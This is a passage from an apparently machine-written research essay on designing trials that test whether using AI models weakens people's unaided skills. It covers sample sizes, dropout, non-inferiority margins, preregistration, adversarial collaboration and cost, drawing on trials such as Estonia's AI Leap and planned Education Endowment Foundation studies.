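| Maths homework, England | Up to 51 schools | Maths knowledge after six weeks | Education Endowment Foundation, with Verian | 2027 |
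| Science revision, England | Up to 63 schools | Unaided test one to two weeks later | Education Endowment Foundation, with the Behavioural Insights Team | 2027 |
| Biology lessons, England | Up to 20 schools | Learning, retention after about three weeks, and judgment about when to use AI | Education Endowment Foundation, with the University of Leeds and others | 2027 |

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, is the most ambitious. According to Apolitical, its first year covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools and cost €4 million, split equally between the education ministry and private partners. Students got a version of ChatGPT designed to guide them towards an answer with questions instead of supplying it. Euronews (2026) reports that the programme will train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers over two years, and Eurydice, a European education network, reports that it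 is expanding across general and vocational education.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains why the company wanted longer studies. In its earlier trial with more than 300 college students, those offered ChatGPT's "study mode" for sessions of about 40 minutes scored roughly 15% higher than the control group on a microeconomics exam, but showed no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI and its partners have since developed measures that track the same student over time, including recall, persistence and tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory. If students take these tests without help, the Estonian trial could show whether effects last for months and provide some evidence on basic abilities.

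Widespread AI use and low early take-up of the app may limit what the trial can show. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT, so it will be hard to find a comparison group that does without AI. The trial may therefore be better at comparing guided use with ordinary use than with no use. By March 2026, about two months after the app's release, 7,700 students had activated accounts. Just under half of them used it each week, which is fewer than one in five of all the students. If the app raised weekly users' scores by 0.20 standard deviations and did nothing for the others, the average gain among all students offered it would be less than 0.04.

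The measure of persistence could be misleading too, because part of OpenAI's system scores students' behaviour from their conversations with the model. A student who closed the app and spent an hour solving the problem on paper might appear to have given up. Exam results and classroom observations, which the system can include, would help catch such cases. They would also provide a check that doesn't rely on a company assessing its own product.

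The English trials are shorter but have clearer comparisons. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how young people learn* (2026) describes plans to compare revision with guided AI, standard AI and no AI, which should help to separate the effect of having a model from the effect of how it responds. The biology trial will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. These results would be valuable, but experiments have already measured knowledge over a few weeks. The pupils will be between 13 and 15, so they too will have learned to read and count without ChatGPT.

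Accelerate, a US organisation, commissioned independent evaluations of classroom AI tools during the 2025–26 school year. It has promised to publish a summary of every evaluation, including those with disappointing results. This should reduce the kind of publication bias that may have inflated earlier estimates of ChatGPT's benefits.

### Longer trials are possible

Cost and logistics don't explain all of the gaps. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of GPT-4o with 981 people, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They recruited participants online and paid each $100, or about $98,000 in total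 for those who finished, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It did not test reasoning, knowledge or any skill. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Alam describes these as "dose-dependent increases", which suggests that the extra chatting caused them. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may have both felt lonelier and chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have had other causes, such as the time of year.

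A trial of the same size could have measured how using a model affects unaided reasoning. If half of the 981 people had used a model and half had not, a test of unaided reasoning at the end would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the loss in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment. Longer studies with unaided tests are feasible too. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Chung and colleagues in which 770 Taiwanese high school students took a five-month programming course with a GPT-4o tutor and then sat a certification exam without it. Students whose practice problems adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those who got the problems in a fixed order. Because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show how five months of using it affected their skills.

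Fang and colleagues' participants chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. A trial designed to detect changes in reasoning would probably need people to use a model much more than that, and for work they would otherwise have to think through themselves.

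## What an adequate evidence base would contain

A longer trial would still settle little if researchers tested the wrong abilities or compared the wrong groups. Most existing studies get some part of the design right, so the components of a better study already exist, but few studies combine them.

### What to measure

An adequate evidence base would include tests of the same people with and without a model. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran an experiment with 573 consultants, some of whom received ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants outscored the control group on three tasks, but the experiment found no evidence that they answered technical questions any better without ChatGPT afterwards. A firm that looked only at the task scores might overestimate what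 its consultants had learned.

The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for studying how people check whether claims are true. It randomly assigns people to four groups: one sees an AI's verdict first, one judges the evidence before seeing the verdict, one checks claims without AI, and one does an unrelated activity. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after the unrelated activity. Both kinds of practice therefore taught people something, which a study could not have shown without the last group. If people who practised with AI also score 20 points higher whenever they have it, Trattner calls the pattern "verification on loan" relative to practising without AI.

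Trattner suggests an unaided test one to two weeks after practice, and later ones for tools that people use repeatedly at school or work. The questions should be new and vary in how closely they resemble the practice. For someone who practised on health claims, a near test of transfer might use another health claim that calls for similar evidence, while a far test might use a political claim that calls for the same strategy. Researchers could give the intermediate tests to only a random half of each group to check whether repeated testing is hiding a loss.

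To measure how well people catch errors, researchers need to decide at random which of the model's answers are wrong, as Shaw and Nave did. They can do this even at a realistic error rate. If the model is wrong on 2% of tasks, 1,000 people doing 50 tasks each will see about 1,000 errors in total, even though each person will see only about one.

To measure calibration, researchers can ask people to state the probability that each of their answers is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Someone who is right 60% of the time but always says 90% scores 0.33, while someone equally accurate who always says 60% scores 0.24. Trattner points out that researchers can't calculate this score from a slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain", because it doesn't give a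 probability.

Researchers should also log what people do with models, because memories of use are unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, 37 people said they had not used the model, but chat records show that about six of them had sent it at least one message. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. The study had some ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks and others for one day. Two weeks later, the first group reported using AI much less than the second, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference between the groups.

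*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends recording both hours of use and what people repeatedly do, such as whether they still define problems themselves, write the first version and check the result.

Finally, some tests should cover basic abilities that participants have not practised. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) shows that this is feasible. Its participants took parts of a standard intelligence test, did eight sessions of puzzles and other tasks over four weeks with or without ChatGPT, and then took the same parts again. But the sessions lasted only four to eight hours in total, and the researchers did not record how much participants used ChatGPT.

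### Designs for people who keep using models

Many people now refuse to work without AI, as METR found with software developers, but they may agree to be told how to use it. Researchers can then randomly assign them to ask for answers, ask for hints, or attempt the task first. Contractor and Reyes describe one such experiment, in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. On a later test without help, students who had used AI with a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides. Students who had used AI without the structure scored 0.09 higher, which is close to no effect.

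An experiment can continue after the first lesson. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) gave undergraduates the same kind of AI-assisted introduction, then randomly assigned them to different practice schedules or to studying with AI as they liked. They followed the students for seven weeks and concluded that lasting learning depended on how the later practice was organised. Every group had access to a model, so this study can't measure the effect of that access.

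A staggered rollout lets researchers compare people who have the tool with people who don't have it yet. OpenAI reports that countries introducing its education products typically do so in phases. If a ministry randomly chose which schools went first, researchers could compare them with the schools still waiting. The comparison ends when the last schools join, so it suits effects that appear within a year or two.

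The order of adoption matters because schools or students who adopt AI early may be unusual. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Few other studies have followed the same people for so long, but nobody randomised when these students started using AI.

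Researchers can also schedule periods without a model. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Of the people assigned to two weeks without AI, 86% completed the final survey, and 81% of those complied fully. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and later felt more competent, but the researchers did not test their abilities. A reasoning test taken without AI at the start and end would show whether people recover, or improve, when they stop using it. The participants may not be typical, since they had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

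Unplanned outages could provide similar evidence from people who would never volunteer. Researchers would need an agreement with an employer, records of who uses the tool, and a short test ready before the outage.

Following a cohort for years raises a different problem, because a change in scores could come from the models or from the people. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* suggests testing people periodically without AI or with a fixed model. Suppose a group scores 75 with the latest model in 2027 and 88 with the latest one in 2030, but its score with the 2027 model falls from 75 to 73. The newer model then added 15 points, and 2 points were lost for some other reason, perhaps a change in the people's own ability. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers should use a fixed model that they can download and keep. People may also get out of practice with an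 old model, so researchers should test them without AI as well.

### One trial worked through

Suppose researchers want to know whether a year of ordinary model use lowers university students' ability to build a written argument. They test everyone unaided, then randomly assign half the students to use models as they like for coursework and half to do without. A year later, everyone writes about a new topic without help.

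A study needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 390 people per group for a difference of 0.20, the size of the loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Halving the difference to 0.10 quadruples the number to about 1,570.

Some students told not to use a model will use one anyway. If a third of them use one as much as the model group does, a true effect of 0.10 shrinks to 0.067, and the required sample rises to about 3,500 students per group. The six-month workplace trial by Dillon and colleagues shows how large this dilution can be. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), workers who used the AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, but the average reduction among everyone offered it was 1.4 hours.

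If 30% of the students then drop out, the researchers must recruit about 5,000 per group, or 10,000 in all. A 30% loss over a year would be low, since Zhao and colleagues lost 29% of their participants within about five weeks, and 32% of the patent lawyers did not finish a three-month study.

The table applies the same formula to some existing studies. The calculations use equal group sizes where the exact split is not available, and leave out statistical adjustments that could improve precision.

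| Study | People compared | Length of use | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | 0.78 SD |
| Autor and colleagues, unaided task | 91 | Three months | 0.63 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Up to 35 minutes | 0.39 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 585 | About 10 minutes | 0.23 SD |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 | Six months | 0.07 SD, but no unaided test |

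A good starting test can make the trial much smaller. If students' scores on it correlate at 0.7 with their final scores, adjusting for the starting scores removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² is 0.49), so the researchers need about 2,600 recruits per group instead of 5,000.

Assigning whole classes instead of individual students increases the number of students a trial needs, because students in the same class tend to have similar scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes of 30, the trial needs 3.9 times as many students. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, in which the LearnLM Team randomised 48 maths classrooms and analysed 1,423 students. Under the same assumption, that trial would be about as precise as one that randomised 370 students individually. Adjusting for starting scores also improves precision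 when whole classes are assigned.

Recruiting more people does not fix the bias that dropout can cause. Suppose 30% of each group drops out and the students who finish do equally well in both groups. If the model users who dropped out would have scored a third of a standard deviation lower than the non-users who dropped out, the trial will show no difference when the true effect is a loss of 0.10 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn far more. The researchers running the student trial should therefore spend part of their budget on persuading people to return for the last test, including those who broke the rules.

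### When a small loss is small enough

Riva and colleagues set out seven propositions that experiments could refute. The first is that people will learn less when a model's solutions replace the steps that build skill than when they still do those steps. The second is that hints, explanations and attempting a problem first will produce more lasting learning than ready-made solutions. The third is that such help will be no worse than having no AI, within a margin set in advance. Two more concern the friction for less competent users and the effect of outages on teams, both discussed earlier. The remaining two are that shared tools that encode top performers' methods will raise average quality, and that relying on the same models will make teams' solutions more alike unless people also work independently.

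The third proposition requires a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as convenience. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss they would accept. As Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain, the whole plausible range for the difference has to lie above that limit. With a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, results for a group using hints might look like this:

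| Difference from the group without AI | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.08 to +0.04 | Non-inferior |
| −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.05 | Undecided |
| −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | Worse, but non-inferior |
| −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.12 | Worse by more than the margin |

A statistically nonsignificant difference, as in the second row, is commonly mistaken for evidence of safety. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* found this mistake in seven of 16 studies. The third row shows that "non-inferior" can describe a real loss. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the margin, yet *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of major medical journals, found that more than half of the articles did not try to justify the margin they used.

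Researchers could borrow a method from the US Food and Drug Administration. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes the steps, which are to estimate how much the existing treatment helps compared with a placebo, take the low end of the plausible range, and typically require the new treatment to preserve at least half of that benefit. In education, the existing treatment is practising without AI, and the closest thing to a placebo is the group in Trattner's design that does something unrelated. If practice raises scores by 0.30 to 0.50 standard deviations, half of the low end gives a margin of 0.15. For a skill such as spotting tumours, hospitals might reasonably insist on preserving more than half of the benefit.

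Riva and colleagues add that finishing faster can't make up for a failure on learning. This rule is sensible for analysing a trial, since otherwise almost any tool could pass by saving time. But a school might accept a slightly larger loss in learning if students could use the hours saved to learn something else. It should make that choice when setting the margin, before anyone has seen the results.

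If a third of the comparison group in one of these trials secretly uses a model, a true loss of 0.12 will look like 0.08. That is within a margin of 0.10, so researchers could declare a harmful tool safe. In an ordinary trial, the smaller difference would make the harm harder to detect. Researchers should therefore analyse the people who followed their instructions as well as the full groups, although the people who complied may also differ in other ways. A clear conclusion would need both analyses to agree.

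### What would count against each position

Liu and colleagues worry that losses build up with use, so their view must be tested over time. A gap in unaided scores that grew from 0.10 standard deviations after three months to 0.30 after a year would support it. A precise estimate showing that the gap stayed the same, or closed after two weeks without a model, would count against it. So would a year-long trial that ruled out losses larger than the non-inferiority margin in several skills. Non-inferiority in one skill would be much weaker evidence, because they worry about general competence.

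Cash and colleagues would be wrong about skills if people who handed over practice did just as well on delayed unaided tests as people who had practised. They would be too optimistic about basic abilities if heavy use lowered working memory or attention on tests unrelated to the work people had handed over. Detecting such a decline would take a large, long trial, because any effect on these abilities is probably small.

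Clark and Chalmers claim that a tool can be part of someone's mind. People may conclude from this that losses of unaided ability don't matter while the tool is available. A trial could test that conclusion, although no test score could refute the original claim. Researchers would plant errors in the model's answers and compare people whose unaided skill had declined with people whose skill had not. If the first group missed more errors, unaided ability would matter even to someone who cared only about how well the person and the model did together. If both groups caught the same number over a wide range of tasks, and outages were rare, there would be less reason to worry about unaided scores.

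### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the outcome or margin that suits them after they see the data. A study that compares two ways of using AI with each of two comparison groups has four tests to choose from. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. A useful registration would specify the main comparison, the delay before testing, the smallest effect that matters, and how the researchers will handle dropouts.

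Researchers can still change their plans, but readers can see the change. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare scores at the start and end of the study but later included all the surveys in between. They reported this change, along with an analysis closer to the original plan, which gave similar results.

Critics may still consider a preregistered test unfair, so in an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design the test together. A well-known example in psychology concerns the "Linda problem", in which people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if the wording was clear and people estimated how many of 100 such women fitted each description. Daniel Kahneman disagreed. They agreed on experiments with Barbara Mellers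 as arbiter and published the results together in 2001. People still made the error with one of the wordings Hertwig had proposed, as Kahneman had predicted. The two still interpreted the findings differently, but they had narrowed their disagreement.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars reported mostly minor personal conflicts but more work at the start than in ordinary collaborations. People who had refused to take part might have given a less favourable account.

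A collaboration on language models could include someone who expects skills to decline broadly, someone who expects only particular skills to decline, and someone who would rather test people while they use their tools. They would probably disagree most about which tests to use and how long to wait before giving them. Agreeing on these beforehand would make it harder for anyone whose prediction failed to dismiss the result, though the third member could still accept the result but dispute its importance.

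### Records, tests and funding

Trials would be more informative if researchers could combine test scores with records of use, which AI companies mostly control. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for data sets that cover long periods of interaction, and for collecting conversations together with measures of what happens to the people who have them. It also notes that studies which log conversations raise privacy concerns, attract only some kinds of people and may change how participants use a chatbot.

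Researchers could often use summary figures instead of conversations. With a participant's consent, a company could calculate how often she uses a model and how often she asks for complete answers. An independent body would link these figures to her test scores and give researchers the data without her name. Outsiders would still need to check the company's calculations against a sample of conversations, which participants could agree to share. Access to the linked data could also be limited to certain researchers. Wiles and colleagues publish their analysis code but give their data only to certified academics who sign an agreement and use it for non-commercial review.

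Having a model estimate people's abilities from their chats would be cheaper, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. A more basic problem for studies of skill is that a chat shows how someone performs with help.

A shared set of tests would let researchers compare results from different countries and years. OpenAI has promised to release its measurement system for schools and universities as a public resource, which could provide some of the tests. Learning platforms could collect answers with little extra effort. In some sessions on the maths platform ALEKS, about one in every 30 questions is a randomly chosen check on earlier material, according to Rismanchian and colleagues. Other platforms could do the same, provided that students answered some of these questions under supervision. Whoever maintains the tests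 would need to keep some questions secret, so that neither students nor models had seen the answers.

Funding has to outlast the products. According to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, OpenAI's Learning Lab aims to keep a research network going through future model releases, but it also aims to inform OpenAI's products. A company's role can extend further. Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted the patent study itself, and that MIT's ethics committee determined that the university was not engaged in the research. AI companies could instead pay into a fund that independent scientists control, with enough money committed at the start to follow people for ten years.

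### Costs and objections

Paying people $40 a week to go without AI, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost $2,080 per person for a year, or up to $10.4 million for 5,000 people. That is more than twice the €4 million first-year cost of Estonia's AI Leap programme. A starting test that strongly predicts final scores could halve the cost by reducing the number of people needed. Comparing two ways of using a model would be far cheaper. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations with 30% dropout would take about 560 people per group, and paying each of them $200 to take the tests would cost about $224,000 in total.

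*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that long-term studies are hard to scale, that researchers can seldom trace changes in people's lives to particular model behaviours, and that the evidence usually arrives too late to shape the models. Researchers can address the second problem by randomly assigning people to models that differ in one behaviour, such as whether they give hints or answers. The delay is harder to avoid. Participants in a ten-year study would use several generations of models, but the study could still show whether letting models do work that people would otherwise practise has lasting effects.

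Deciding who may use a model also raises ethical objections. A student without one may get lower marks for coursework than her classmates, and a student told to use one may learn less. Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which group will do better. Researchers might reasonably compare a hint-giving tutor with ordinary teaching, but after the results from Turkey it would be hard to justify telling children to copy answers for a year. Researchers should also exempt people who need a model because of a disability, and keep marks from the trial out of students' official grades.

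Offering the tool to the control group later reduces the unfairness of withholding it. Cruces and colleagues offered their control group the assistant after the experiment, and 62% were interested. In a long trial, giving the control group the tool would end the comparison, so researchers would have to decide how many years people could fairly wait. An independent committee could review the results each year and stop the trial early if either group was clearly doing worse.

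Another risk of unaided tests at work is that an employer could use them to decide whom to dismiss. Riva and colleagues recommend using such tests to monitor the organisation rather than to screen individuals. If researchers gave employers only group averages, workers would have less reason to refuse the tests or cheat on them by using a model.
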